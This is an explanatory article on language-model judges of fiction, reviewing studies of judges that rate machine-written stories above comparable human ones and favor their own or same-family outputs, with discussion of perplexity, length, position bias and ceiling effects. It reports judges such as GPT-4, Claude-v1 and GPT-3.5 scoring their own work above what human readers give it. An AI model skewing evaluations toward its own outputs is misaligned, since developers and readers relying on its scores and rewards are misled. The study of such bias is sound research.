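# Language-model judges favoring machine-written fiction and their own outputs

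## How language models judge fiction, and three kinds of favoritism

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. These models can write stories and poems on request, and since about 2023 researchers and developers have also used them to grade such writing. A *model judge* is a language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. Its verdicts help determine models' places in public rankings of writing ability and, in some training methods, what the next model learns to write.

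Several studies have found that some language-model judges rate machine-written fiction well above human fiction that human readers like about as much, and that some favor their own stories or those of closely related models. Researchers disagree about the cause. Judges may reward a familiar style or text they can easily predict. Some of the machine-written stories may also be better.

### Why anyone uses a model judge

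A program can check the answer to a sum or test whether code works, but it can't check whether a story is good, because one prompt can lead to countless good stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *LitBench*, a collection of paired stories for testing judges. The alternative is to use human readers, but experts, meaning people trained in writing or literature, are slow and expensive.

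Expert evaluation of fiction is expensive. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues hired ten experts, including professors of creative writing and literary agents, to read 48 short stories of about 1,400 words each. For each story, an expert answered fourteen yes-or-no questions and explained each answer in writing. Experts were paid $80 for each batch of four stories, which took 2 to 2.5 hours. Three experts read each story, so evaluating one story cost about $60.

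In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) also spent about $60 on judging, which covered an entire training run. They taught a small model to write long stories, using scores from Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the main part of the reward, the number that training pushes a model to raise. The run had 160 steps, with eight prompts per step and six stories per prompt, which makes 7,680 stories to score. At the rates Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, having one expert read each story would cost around $154,000 and take roughly 4,000 hours, compared with 48 hours for the whole training run.

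Human verdicts are also noisy. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* reached only moderate agreement on individual questions (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though their total scores for a story correlated at 0.69. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) cites low agreement, along with cost and delay, as a reason researchers have turned to models. But a model judge is useful only if its verdicts track those of readers, and in fiction they do so loosely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best unmodified judge that Fein and colleagues tested, agreed with Reddit users' preferences in 73% of story pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

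### Two ways of asking

A judge can score one text on a scale. An invented prompt for this might read:

> Read the story below. Rate its originality from 1 (worn out) to 5 (strikingly new). Reply with the number only.

Or it can choose between two texts:

> Below are two stories written for the same prompt, Story A and Story B. Which is the better piece of fiction? Reply with A or B only.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of language models as judges, described both formats and their drawbacks. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of stories, and twenty stories already make 190 pairs. Scoring needs only one reading per story, but scores can miss small differences and may shift with a different judge. They can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *The Limits of Automatic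 Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), the Llama judge gave machine stories near-perfect scores, which left almost nothing to rank them by.

Researchers often examine the probabilities behind a judge's printed reply. Before a model prints a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. If "A" gets 0.6 and "B" gets 0.2, story A's share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which measures the judge's preference more finely than the letter alone. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers can similarly average the five numbers, weighting each by its probability.

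### Three preferences under one name

Zheng and colleagues focused mainly on chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human graders in 85% of cases, more often than the human graders agreed with one another (81%). They also suspected that language-model judges favor their own answers, and called this *self-enhancement bias*, a term from social psychology.

They tested for self-favoritism by comparing how often each model's answers won under a model judge and under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. They drew no conclusion because the data were limited, the differences were small, and the judges that favored themselves also favored some other models. They also noted that a cleaner experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style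 without changing its quality.

Judges sometimes favor writing by other models, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of favoritism. A *preference for machine text* is a tendency to rate machine-written work above comparable human work, whichever model wrote it. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. *Same-family preference* is a tendency to overrate the outputs of other models from the judge's developer or model line, as can happen when one Claude model grades another.

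An invented example shows how the three kinds of favoritism differ. Human readers score three sets of stories blind, meaning they aren't told who or what wrote them. One set is by a human writer, one is by a model called Alder-1, and one is by Birch-1, a model from a different company. The readers give each set an average of 6 out of 10. Three model judges then score the same stories, also blind. The judges are Cedar-1, which is unrelated to Alder-1 or Birch-1; Alder-1, which wrote one of the sets; and Birch-2, a newer model from the company that made Birch-1.

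| Judge | Human writer | Alder-1 | Birch-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar-1 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Alder-1 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Birch-2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Cedar-1 prefers machine text and is unrelated to either machine author. Alder-1 shows only self-preference, since it treats Birch-1 exactly as it treats the human. Birch-2 shows only same-family preference. Without the Birch-1 column, the rows for Cedar-1 and Alder-1 would be identical. A study with only one machine author in effect lacks that column, so it cannot distinguish self-preference from a general preference for machine text. A study whose judges wrote none of the stories cannot detect self-preference, however strong it is.

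Papers often call any of these results "self-preference". Tutone and colleagues use the word for their Llama judge, although five other models wrote all the machine stories it graded, so in the terms above they found a preference for machine text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as favoring one's own outputs over texts by people or by other models, which combines two comparisons. Other work distinguishes these results more strictly. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) estimates "self-bias" and "family-bias" separately, as does Judgemark, a test of creative-writing judges in EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) lets no judge grade its own output and describes what it measures as "not ordinary self-preference".

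In the POLARIS tests, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, gave its own stories an average of 72.4, published human stories 68.7 and Claude Opus 4.6's stories 61.8. The human stories scored higher than those of every model except GPT-5.4, so a general preference for machine text cannot explain the ranking. GPT-5.4's lead over the human writers could come from self-preference or from good writing. Gemini 3 Flash also ranked GPT-5.4 first when choosing between pairs from a smaller set, which is some evidence for good writing. The study's human readers compared only smaller models, so their ratings cannot settle which explanation is right.

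### Familiar, predictable or better

One of the candidate explanations needs a measure of how easy a text is to predict. The usual measure is *perplexity*, the exponential of a model's average negative log-probability per token. For a text of N tokens, let p₁ be the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on up to p_N. Then:

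$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{-\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 - \cdots - \ln p_N}{N}\right)$$

The sentence "The rain stopped." has four tokens if each word and the period count as one. If a model gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, in that order, the negative natural logarithms are 1.386, 2.079, 1.386 and 0.693. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens. If the sentence is instead "The rain apologized." and the new verb has a probability of 1/1024, with the other probabilities unchanged, perplexity rises to 16. One unexpected word has quadrupled the perplexity, and unexpected words are part of what readers value in fiction.

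Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a sentence that is predictable to one judge may not be to another. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes that judges prefer their own text because it has low perplexity for them, and that they favor other low-perplexity text in the same way. If so, a conventional human story should score as well as a machine story of the same perplexity, and an odd story should lose as much whether a human or a machine wrote it. Perplexity could also explain favoritism within model families, because related models predict each other's text more easily. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, perplexity was about 2 for same-family text and about 4 for the rest.

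The familiar-style explanation is related but separate. It holds that the judge favors habits it shares with the author, such as stock phrases, paragraph shapes or hopeful endings. In a stronger version, the judge recognizes its own work. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of other writers 73.5% of the time, and that training models to get better at this raised their self-preference correspondingly. The familiar-style explanation predicts that a judge will favor its own stories most, followed by those of models in the same family, unrelated models and finally people. It also predicts that rewriting a story in a different style while keeping its plot will remove the advantage.

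Machine-styled prose is usually also easy for a model to predict, so the effects of style and predictability on a judge's scores are hard to separate. A famous fairy tale would separate them, because a model trained on many copies of it will predict it easily, though its prose is nothing like a chatbot's. The tale should score well if predictability raises scores, but gain nothing if machine style does.

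Machine stories may also score higher because they are better. If so, human readers who judge blind should rank the stories the same way, and unrelated judges should agree with one another. Quality cannot explain why two judges score the *same* story differently, each favoring its own model family, because both read the same text. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because Rajendhran and colleagues warn that model judges may share blind spots, for instance about prose style, which would also make them agree. Quality and bias can also both contribute, so a lead of two points could be one point of merit and one of bias.

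### What else can move a score

Four other influences can pass for favoritism or hide it.

Length is the best-known feature of a text that sways language-model judges. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. Later judges also differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested lengthened answers and found that three judges favored the longer version, a Claude model leaned toward the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In Fein and colleagues' Reddit pairs, human readers preferred the longer story 65.25% of the time before the researchers corrected for length. Either readers also favor length or longer stories tend to be better. Chakrabarty and colleagues' models wrote stories 20 to 50% shorter than intended,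 so the researchers had them expand each draft until it came within 200 words of its human counterpart.

Order of presentation affects only the choice format, but there it can outweigh everything else. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two texts and asked again, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. A judge choosing at random would reverse half the time, so the higher rates mean that the judge was largely choosing a position. An earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, with 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments, found that this bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two texts. This complicates tests of favoritism, which need texts of similar quality to be fair. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and either average the results or count a reversal as a tie. However, counting a reversal as a tie hides any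 real preference the judge had for one author.

A judge that scores its own stories higher than human readers do may be lenient toward all stories. If Alder-1 gives its own stories 8 where human readers give them 6, the two-point gap isn't self-preference if Alder-1 adds two points to everyone's stories. Comparing the judge's scores for itself with its scores for others removes the effect of leniency but can still mislead, because Alder-1 may really write better than the others. Spiliopoulou and colleagues find one or the other of these mistakes in much of the earlier work. Awuni and colleagues use a safer comparison, which holds the author fixed and changes the judge. In this example, that means testing whether Alder-1's stories score higher under Alder-1 than under unrelated judges, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency.

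The choice of human writers matters at least as much. Chakrabarty and colleagues used stories from *The New Yorker*, by authors including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. Those stories passed 84.7% of the experts' tests, while stories by 2023 models passed between 9% and 30%. Tutone and colleagues took their human stories from a Reddit forum, which sets a much lower standard. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding amateur writers but decided against it, partly because an estimated 33 to 46% of crowd workers already used language models for their tasks, so some of the "human" stories might not have been human. A preference for machine text is defined relative to *comparable* human work, and only readers' ratings of both sets of stories can establish that they are comparable.

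## A Llama judge and 200 short stories, 2026

Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by language models, and had both volunteers and a Llama model score all 200 blind on eleven dimensions of creativity. Because people rated both sets, the researchers did not have to assume that the sets were comparable. The volunteers rated them about equally, but the Llama model gave the machine stories a higher average on every dimension.

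### How the experiment worked

The human stories come from WritingPrompts, a collection that Fan, Lewis and Dauphin introduced in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018). It covers three years of posts on the Reddit forum of the same name, where users post story premises and others write stories in response. Its 303,358 stories average 734.5 words. The writers are mostly amateurs, their stories need not meet every requirement of the premise, and misspellings are common. The collection is older than ChatGPT, so it is unlikely that a chatbot wrote any of the human stories.

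Tutone and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 100 premises from the same collection for the machine stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 stories, which had to be between 200 and 500 words long. The researchers also told the models to vary the length, because a model that gets the same instructions repeatedly tends to write stories of nearly identical length.

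The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta that anyone can download. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity. Each dimension had a short definition. Value, for example, meant that the story was enriching, interesting or emotionally engaging, and elaboration meant rich detail and a well-developed idea.

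At first the researchers asked for all eleven scores in one reply, but the scores rose and fell together. They suspected a halo effect, in which a good mark for fluency raises the mark for originality. So they made a separate request for each score, containing only the general instructions, one definition and one story. They did this three times, for a total of 6,600 requests.

The human ratings came from 115 volunteers, who used a website that showed them one random story at a time. They ranged from professors to people with no connection to a university and could stop whenever they liked. They completed 441 evaluations, about four per person and 2.2 per story.

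The table gives average scores for five of the eleven dimensions.

| Dimension | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

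The volunteers gave machine stories the higher average on ten of the eleven dimensions, all except surprise, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge's differences were significant on all eleven.

The count of significant differences, two against eleven, exaggerates the disagreement between the judge and the volunteers. The judge rated machine stories 0.10 higher on creativity and the volunteers rated them 0.11 higher, but only the judge's difference was significant, because its scores hardly varied. On elaboration, the volunteers favored the machine stories by more than the judge did.

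Subtracting the volunteers' preference for machine stories from the judge's is more informative. Averaged over eleven dimensions, the judge favors machine stories by 0.40 points and the volunteers by 0.14. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the difference between judge and volunteers exceeds two standard errors on authenticity, fluency, flexibility and novelty. It is largest on novelty, where the judge favors machine stories by 0.70 points and the volunteers by 0.15. On the other seven dimensions, these data cannot clearly separate the judge's preference from the volunteers' mild one.

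### Scores that run out at 5

The judge may still favor machine stories more strongly than these differences suggest, because its scores show a *ceiling effect*, in which many scores are already at the top of the scale and better work can't score higher. All 100 machine stories got a perfect 5 on six dimensions (effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity).

The scale's upper limit of 5 can't have created the judge's preference for machine stories, but it hides how large that preference is. If the judge would give a human story 5 and two machine stories 6 and 8 on a scale with no upper limit, all three would get 5 on this one, erasing both the machines' lead and the difference between the two machine stories. For creativity, the judge gave human stories an average of 4.90 and machine stories the maximum, 5.00, so the machines' lead of 0.10 was the largest possible.

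The instructions may help explain why the judge's scores were so much higher than the volunteers'. The volunteers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", while the judge was told to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A competent story can show clear evidence of imagination without being excellent. This difference doesn't explain why the judge favored the machine-written stories, because the same instructions applied to both sets.

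Research on other kinds of text suggests that the scoring format matters too. In *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models propose research hypotheses, 95 to 98% of the judges' scores in scientific fields were 4 or higher out of 5. Head-to-head comparisons spread the same models much further apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Paired answers tied 59.8% of the time when it scored them separately, but it called a tie only 3.9% of the time when it had to compare them directly. On pairs that had tied under separate scoring, its direct choices still matched the reference labels 78.5% of the time.

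The choice of judge also matters. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. Scores for fiction are not always near the maximum either. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) had four models rate stories based on WritingPrompts premises on a scale of 1 to 5. Three small open models gave averages of about 3.5, and GPT-3.5 gave about 1.5, although GPT-3.5 did not score the newest and best machine stories. A different judge, or a request to choose between two stories, might have shown differences that Llama 3.3's scores did not.

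### Does the judge rank human stories as readers do?

A judge that gives every story high marks can still rank the stories correctly. Tutone and colleagues tested this on the human stories, where the judge's scores varied more. They used Kendall's tau, which is the number of story pairs that the judge and the readers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

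The highest tau was 0.31, for elaboration. If there were no ties, this would mean the judge and the readers agreed on the order of about two pairs in three, compared with one in two by chance. Creativity had a tau of 0.23 and surprise 0.01. The results for effectiveness, novelty and usefulness were also too weak to distinguish from chance.

Tutone and colleagues suggest that the judge did best on elaboration because it is relatively objective, with visible signs such as length and detail. They regard the result for surprise as strong evidence that the judge's concept of surprise is "fundamentally misaligned" with that of human readers. But the readers' ratings are also unreliable. Each story's average comes from only about two ratings, so it depends heavily on who happened to read the story, and readers disagree about surprise more than about most qualities.

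Chhun and colleagues collected three human ratings for each story in a set based on WritingPrompts premises and calculated the reliability of the three-person average. Reliability is 0 if the average reflects only chance differences between raters and 1 if another group of raters would reproduce it exactly. Of their six criteria, surprise had the lowest reliability, at 0.28, and complexity had the highest, at 0.56.

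With two ratings instead of three, the reliability for surprise is about 0.21 by standard formulas. Even a judge that knew exactly how surprising the average reader would find each story would reach a tau of only about 0.3. The true limit may be lower, because those raters scored stories from a 2022 collection that included some very bad machine stories, which were easy to agree about. By this standard, the 0.31 for elaboration is better than it looks. The 0.01 for surprise is poor, but a weak relationship is still possible given only 100 stories and such noisy ratings.

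The study's other automatic measures also predicted the volunteers' ratings poorly. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's phrasing does not already appear on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with the volunteers' creativity ratings. Poor measures or noisy ratings could explain these results.

Tutone and colleagues also argue that the judge's creativity scores reflect a different idea of creativity from the volunteers'. The volunteers' ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and not at all to surprise. This suggests that the judge scores detail as if it were imagination, but the evidence is thin. Every machine story got a 5 for creativity, and the human stories averaged 4.90, so the judge's correlations depend on the few human stories that lost a point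 or less. The volunteers also rated a story on all the dimensions in one sitting, while the judge scored each dimension separately to stop one score from influencing another. A halo effect among the volunteers could therefore explain part of the difference.

### Predictable stories and high scores

To test whether the judge rewards predictable text, Tutone and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each story. Across all 200 stories, those with higher perplexity tended to get lower scores from the judge on all eleven dimensions. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty, and weak for surprise and creativity. This is odd because an original story should be harder to predict.

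But combining the two sets can produce such a correlation even if perplexity has no effect on the judge. Suppose every machine story had a perplexity near 8 and a score of 5, while human stories had perplexities near 16 and scores near 4.5, with no relationship between perplexity and score within either set. High perplexity would still predict a low score across both sets, because the high-perplexity stories are the human ones. A correlation across all 200 stories may therefore reflect little more than the judge's preference for machine stories.

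Looking at each set separately removes this problem. Within the machine stories, the correlation with the judge's scores became very weakly *positive*. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the judge rewards predictability, because the scores were so close to the maximum that they barely varied. Six dimensions had no variation at all, and four of the other five averaged 4.90 or more.

Within the human stories, the correlation stayed negative, as expected if the judge rewards predictable text. But the volunteers also rated the less predictable human stories lower, especially for fluency and effectiveness. Misspelled words and garbled sentences raise perplexity, and most readers dislike them. The judge could be penalizing bad sentences, as a human reader would, or unpredictability itself. Distinguishing these explanations requires a different kind of test, such as one that compares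 the judge's choices with people's at each level of perplexity.

It is also unclear which model Tutone and colleagues used to calculate the perplexities. In their results, they say it was the same model as the judge, which would be Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In their methods, they name Llama-3-8B Base, an older and much smaller model that was not trained to follow instructions. The methods description is probably correct, because it is more detailed and gives reasons for the choice.

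The difference matters because the researchers claim a conflict between the judge's "inner" uncertainty and the surprise scores it gives, which requires the judge's own probabilities. If the smaller model supplied them, the result compares one model's predictions with another model's scores. The two models are closely related, so the same stories would probably be hardest for both to predict, but instruction training may have made chatbot prose especially predictable to the judge.

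### What the judge and the volunteers read

The judge apparently never saw the premises. The researchers describe each request as containing only instructions, a definition and the story, and their published template has no place for a premise. Yet two of the definitions depend on the premise. Effectiveness includes whether the story satisfies the prompt, and usefulness is almost entirely about whether the story is a valid response to it.

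This may explain why usefulness received the judge's lowest and most variable scores, 3.53 for human stories and 4.07 for machine stories. The template called for a 3 when a text was too ambiguous or too short to assess. The judge gave all 100 machine stories a 5 for effectiveness without information about what they were supposed to do. The researchers report that the volunteers also saw only the story, so their ratings on these two dimensions have the same problem. The other nine dimensions don't depend on the premise in this way.

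Language could have a wider effect. Of the 115 volunteers, 105 were native Italian speakers and only eight were native English speakers. The website offered each story in both languages. The five models translated their own stories into Italian, and the researchers used one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, to translate the human stories. The website recorded which language each volunteer used, but the paper doesn't give the number who chose Italian.

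Volunteers who read the human stories in Italian read Gemini's translations. Translation programs tend to correct misspellings and smooth out clumsy sentences, both of which are common on the forum. The judge presumably read the English originals, with their mistakes. If so, the judge and many of the volunteers rated different versions of the human stories, which may explain some of their disagreement. This is most likely for fluency, where the judge rated the machine stories 0.57 points higher than the human ones and the volunteers rated them only 0.19 points higher.

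Translation can also flatten a joke or a distinctive voice, which would lower the volunteers' opinion of the human stories. In that case, readers of the originals might have preferred the human stories, and the judge would be further from human taste than the table suggests. Ratings of the English originals by a larger group of English speakers would help settle the question.

### Why this isn't self-preference

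Tutone and colleagues describe the judge's behavior as a systematic self-preference bias and suggest that it favors text resembling the patterns it has learned. But since no Llama model wrote any of the stories, they found a preference for machine text rather than for the judge's own output.

Their explanation could still be right, since chatbots from different companies may share habits that a Llama model recognizes as its own. But the study measures the stories' similarity to Llama's writing only indirectly, through perplexity. Adding Llama stories would have helped, but it would not have been enough, because the other models' stories already had perfect scores on six dimensions and the judge could not have rated its own any higher.

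Some of the judge's preference may also reflect quality. The volunteers leaned slightly toward the machine stories on ten dimensions, and a larger group might have confirmed some of those differences. Quality is a weaker explanation for the preference on novelty, flexibility and fluency, where the judge favored the machine stories much more than the volunteers did, though the translations complicate the result for fluency.

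Length probably doesn't explain the preference. The machine stories had a limit of 500 words, while stories in the full WritingPrompts collection average more than 700. If the sample was typical, a judge that favored long texts would have favored the human stories.

The two sets of stories had different premises, but both sets of premises were random samples from the same collection, so neither was likely to be much easier to write about. Using the same premises for both, as Chhun and colleagues did, would still have removed the doubt. They also showed their judges the premise with each story. One judge, a 13-billion-parameter model called Beluga, gave human stories an average score of 3.42 and stories by five newer models average scores between 3.84 and 4.08. A second judge, based on Mistral-7B, gave similar results. Both rated stories by two larger models at least as highly as their own,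 which would be unexpected if they simply preferred their own writing.

The earlier study therefore found the same kind of preference without the problem of different premises. However, no people rated the newer machine stories, so those stories may really have been better than the human ones. Most of the models that wrote stories were also variants of Llama, as was Beluga, so it is hard to distinguish a preference for machine text from a preference for text by closely related models.

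The 2026 study has human ratings and unrelated authors, but only one judge, which Tutone and colleagues attribute to their computing resources. They warn that models trained on such judgments without human checks could become steadily more uniform. They found that one widely available model, with one set of instructions, rated short machine stories above amateur fiction by a larger margin than a group of mostly Italian readers did. Forum posts with spelling mistakes are easy to outscore, and a judge that marks them down might rate a professional writer's story quite differently.

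## Stories by people and models compared by experts, lay readers and model judges

The Llama judge compared amateur stories from a Reddit forum with stories by chatbots from 2025. In an earlier study, a model judge preferred human stories from the same forum to stories by a much weaker model.

### When judges preferred the human stories

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, compared stories by WritingPrompts users with stories that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote for the same 200 premises. Three certified English teachers and four language models scored all 400 stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance to the premise. The teachers and ChatGPT both preferred the human stories on all four qualities. For enjoyment, the teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.78 and GPT-2's stories 2.59, while ChatGPT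 gave them 2.44 and 1.59. ChatGPT graded more harshly, but its average preference for the human stories across the four qualities (1.01 points) was about as strong as the teachers' (0.87).

ChatGPT and GPT-2 come from the same developer, so any same-family preference was too weak to make up for the difference in quality. But this was an easy test, because GPT-2's stories were much less coherent than the human ones. Chiang and Lee had also trained GPT-2 further on forum stories, so its prose probably resembled a Reddit user's more than a chatbot's, and a preference for chatbot style would have given it little advantage.

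Two weaker models, T0 and text-curie-001, failed even this test, showing no clear preference for either set. ChatGPT tended to give violent or rude stories low marks for enjoyment, which Chiang and Lee attribute to its safety training. This tendency could matter a good deal when judging crime or horror fiction.

In tests by Chhun and colleagues in 2024, Beluga and a judge based on Mistral-7B both scored newer models' stories above human ones, but scored GPT-2's about 0.8 points below them. The researchers trusted these two judges with the newer stories because both had ranked older story generators much as people did. Beluga's rankings of the generators had an average Kendall's tau of 0.70 with people's, close to the 0.73 for a single human rater, but its tau for individual stories was only 0.25. The older generators also differed widely in quality, so ranking them correctly doesn't show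 that a judge can compare people with newer models fairly.

### Sixty people and sixty models

That comparison needs human readers, and the choice of readers affects the result. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas reported the clearest case in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 60 people in the United Kingdom and 60 language models to write creative stories of at most five sentences, each containing three given words. Each writer received four sets of words. For "stamp", "letter" and "send", the story could not be about stamping a letter and sending it. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to models with about a billion parameters. After the researchers removed one participant and any story with fewer than three or more than seven sentences, 431 stories remained.

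They first measured the stories automatically. They counted repeated phrases, measured vocabulary and sentence structure, and calculated three scores based on *semantic distance*, which is how far apart words or texts are in meaning. A program calculates this distance by converting the words or texts into lists of numbers. A story's semantic diversity is its average distance from all the other stories written for the same three words. Its surprise score measures how much the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next, and its novelty score compares the distances among its words with those in the whole collection.

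The human stories scored higher on all three measures and repeated fewer phrases. The machine stories were longer, with more varied vocabulary and more complicated sentences. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. But the measures based on semantic distance are crude. A sentence unrelated to the one before it would raise the surprise score, and the novelty formula also gives higher scores to stories whose words are unusually *close* in meaning.

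Three groups then rated the stories from 1 to 5. The experts, two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, both rated every story. The lay readers, 96 people recruited online, rated 273 stories, with five readers per story. The model judges, versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, also rated every story. The table gives the average scores.

| Quality | Experts, human stories | Experts, machine stories | Lay readers, human stories | Lay readers, machine stories | Model judges, human stories | Model judges, machine stories |
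|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.41 | 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 3.47 | 2.33 | 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 2.96 | 2.01 | 3.74 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 3.33 | 2.86 | 4.14 |

The experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher on creativity. The lay readers rated the machine stories higher by about 1.2 points, and the model judges did so by 1.85. Whether the model judges were biased therefore depends on which group is the standard. They reversed the experts' ranking, but they agreed with the lay readers' ranking and exaggerated the difference by about two-thirds of a point. Experts and lay readers also disagreed about longer literary passages.

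Self-preference can explain very little of the lead that the judges gave machine stories. Each judge's developer had made at most four of the 60 models that wrote stories. If a judge had given two undeserved points to every story by those four, the average score for machine stories would have risen by only about 0.13. The study therefore found a preference for machine text in general, at least by the experts' standard.

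The two experts were psychology students, not editors or novelists, and Ismayilzada and colleagues call them quasi-experts. Each expert read all 431 stories, while lay readers rated about 14 each on average. A reader may find a magical shop in a bustling city inventive at first but tiresome by the twentieth story that includes one. Some of the disagreement between experts and lay readers could therefore come from exposure to many similar stories rather than from training. A model that scores each story in a separate request cannot detect such repetition. Giving lay readers the full set, or experts only a dozen stories, would test the effect of exposure.

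The raters also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each story. The experts were right 94% of the time, the lay readers 81% and the model judges 71%. The experts weren't told who wrote each story, but because they could usually tell, a dislike of machine writing could have lowered their scores. Recognition alone doesn't produce low scores, though, since the lay readers usually recognized the machine stories and still rated them higher. Explaining how they told the two apart, the lay readers described machine stories as verbose and full of "pointless adjectives", and human stories as "more enjoyable". Perhaps they took "creative" to mean elaborate and fantastical, whether or not they liked such writing.

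The researchers used regression to estimate how strongly each measure was related to the creativity scores when the other measures stayed the same. Expert scores rose mainly with semantic diversity. For lay readers and model judges, the best positive predictor was the number of different words in a story, and their scores fell as semantic diversity and novelty rose. The researchers conclude that long, complicated prose can create an illusion of creativity.

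This is plausible, but the regression combined human and machine stories without controlling for who wrote them. The machine stories were longer and less diverse, so a rater who preferred them for any reason would seem to reward length and penalize diversity. The same problem affects Tutone and colleagues' correlation with perplexity. A regression on the machine stories alone would be more convincing.

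### GPT-3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 rate their own stories

In *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used almost the same writing task but had the models rate their own work. The human stories came from an earlier study in which 153 people each wrote seven stories of four to six sentences, with four minutes for each. Four people had rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5, and 997 stories had a complete set of ratings. GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each wrote 1,071 stories from the same sets of words. Each model then rated the human stories and its own stories four times.

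GPT-3.5 and Sonnet both gave their own stories higher scores than human ones. GPT-3.5 never gave one of its own stories less than 3, while it often gave human stories 2 or 3. Sonnet favored its own stories less strongly. By a calculation from the published results, about 86% of its ratings of its own stories were 4 or 5, compared with about 61% of its ratings of human stories. Sonnet also rated the human stories higher than the four people did, who gave them a 4 or 5 about 36% of the time. Although Sonnet is the newer model, its ratings of the human stories matched people's less closely, with a correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.40 for GPT-3.5.

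Haim and colleagues examined which features of a story went with high ratings. They turned each story into a network of its content words, linking words that are close together in a sentence's grammar. In the invented story "The postman stamped the letter. The letter burned," the first sentence links "postman", "stamp" and "letter" to one another, and the second links "letter" to "burn", so "postman" is two steps from "burn". The researchers calculated the average number of steps between words in each network, how many links the words have, how many words are in the largest connected group, and how often two words that share a neighbor are themselves linked. They also included the story's length and its scores for eight emotions, which reflect how many words it contains that are associated with joy, fear and so on.

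A program called XGBoost then used these features to predict whether a rating would be low, middle or high. It builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To see which features mattered, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Suppose the program gives stories a 30% chance of a high rating on average, but gives one story 50%. SHAP might break the 20-point difference into 15 points added by the story's length, 10 added by its joyful words and 5 subtracted for its loosely connected network. Averaging the size of these contributions over many stories, ignoring their signs, shows which features the program relies on most.

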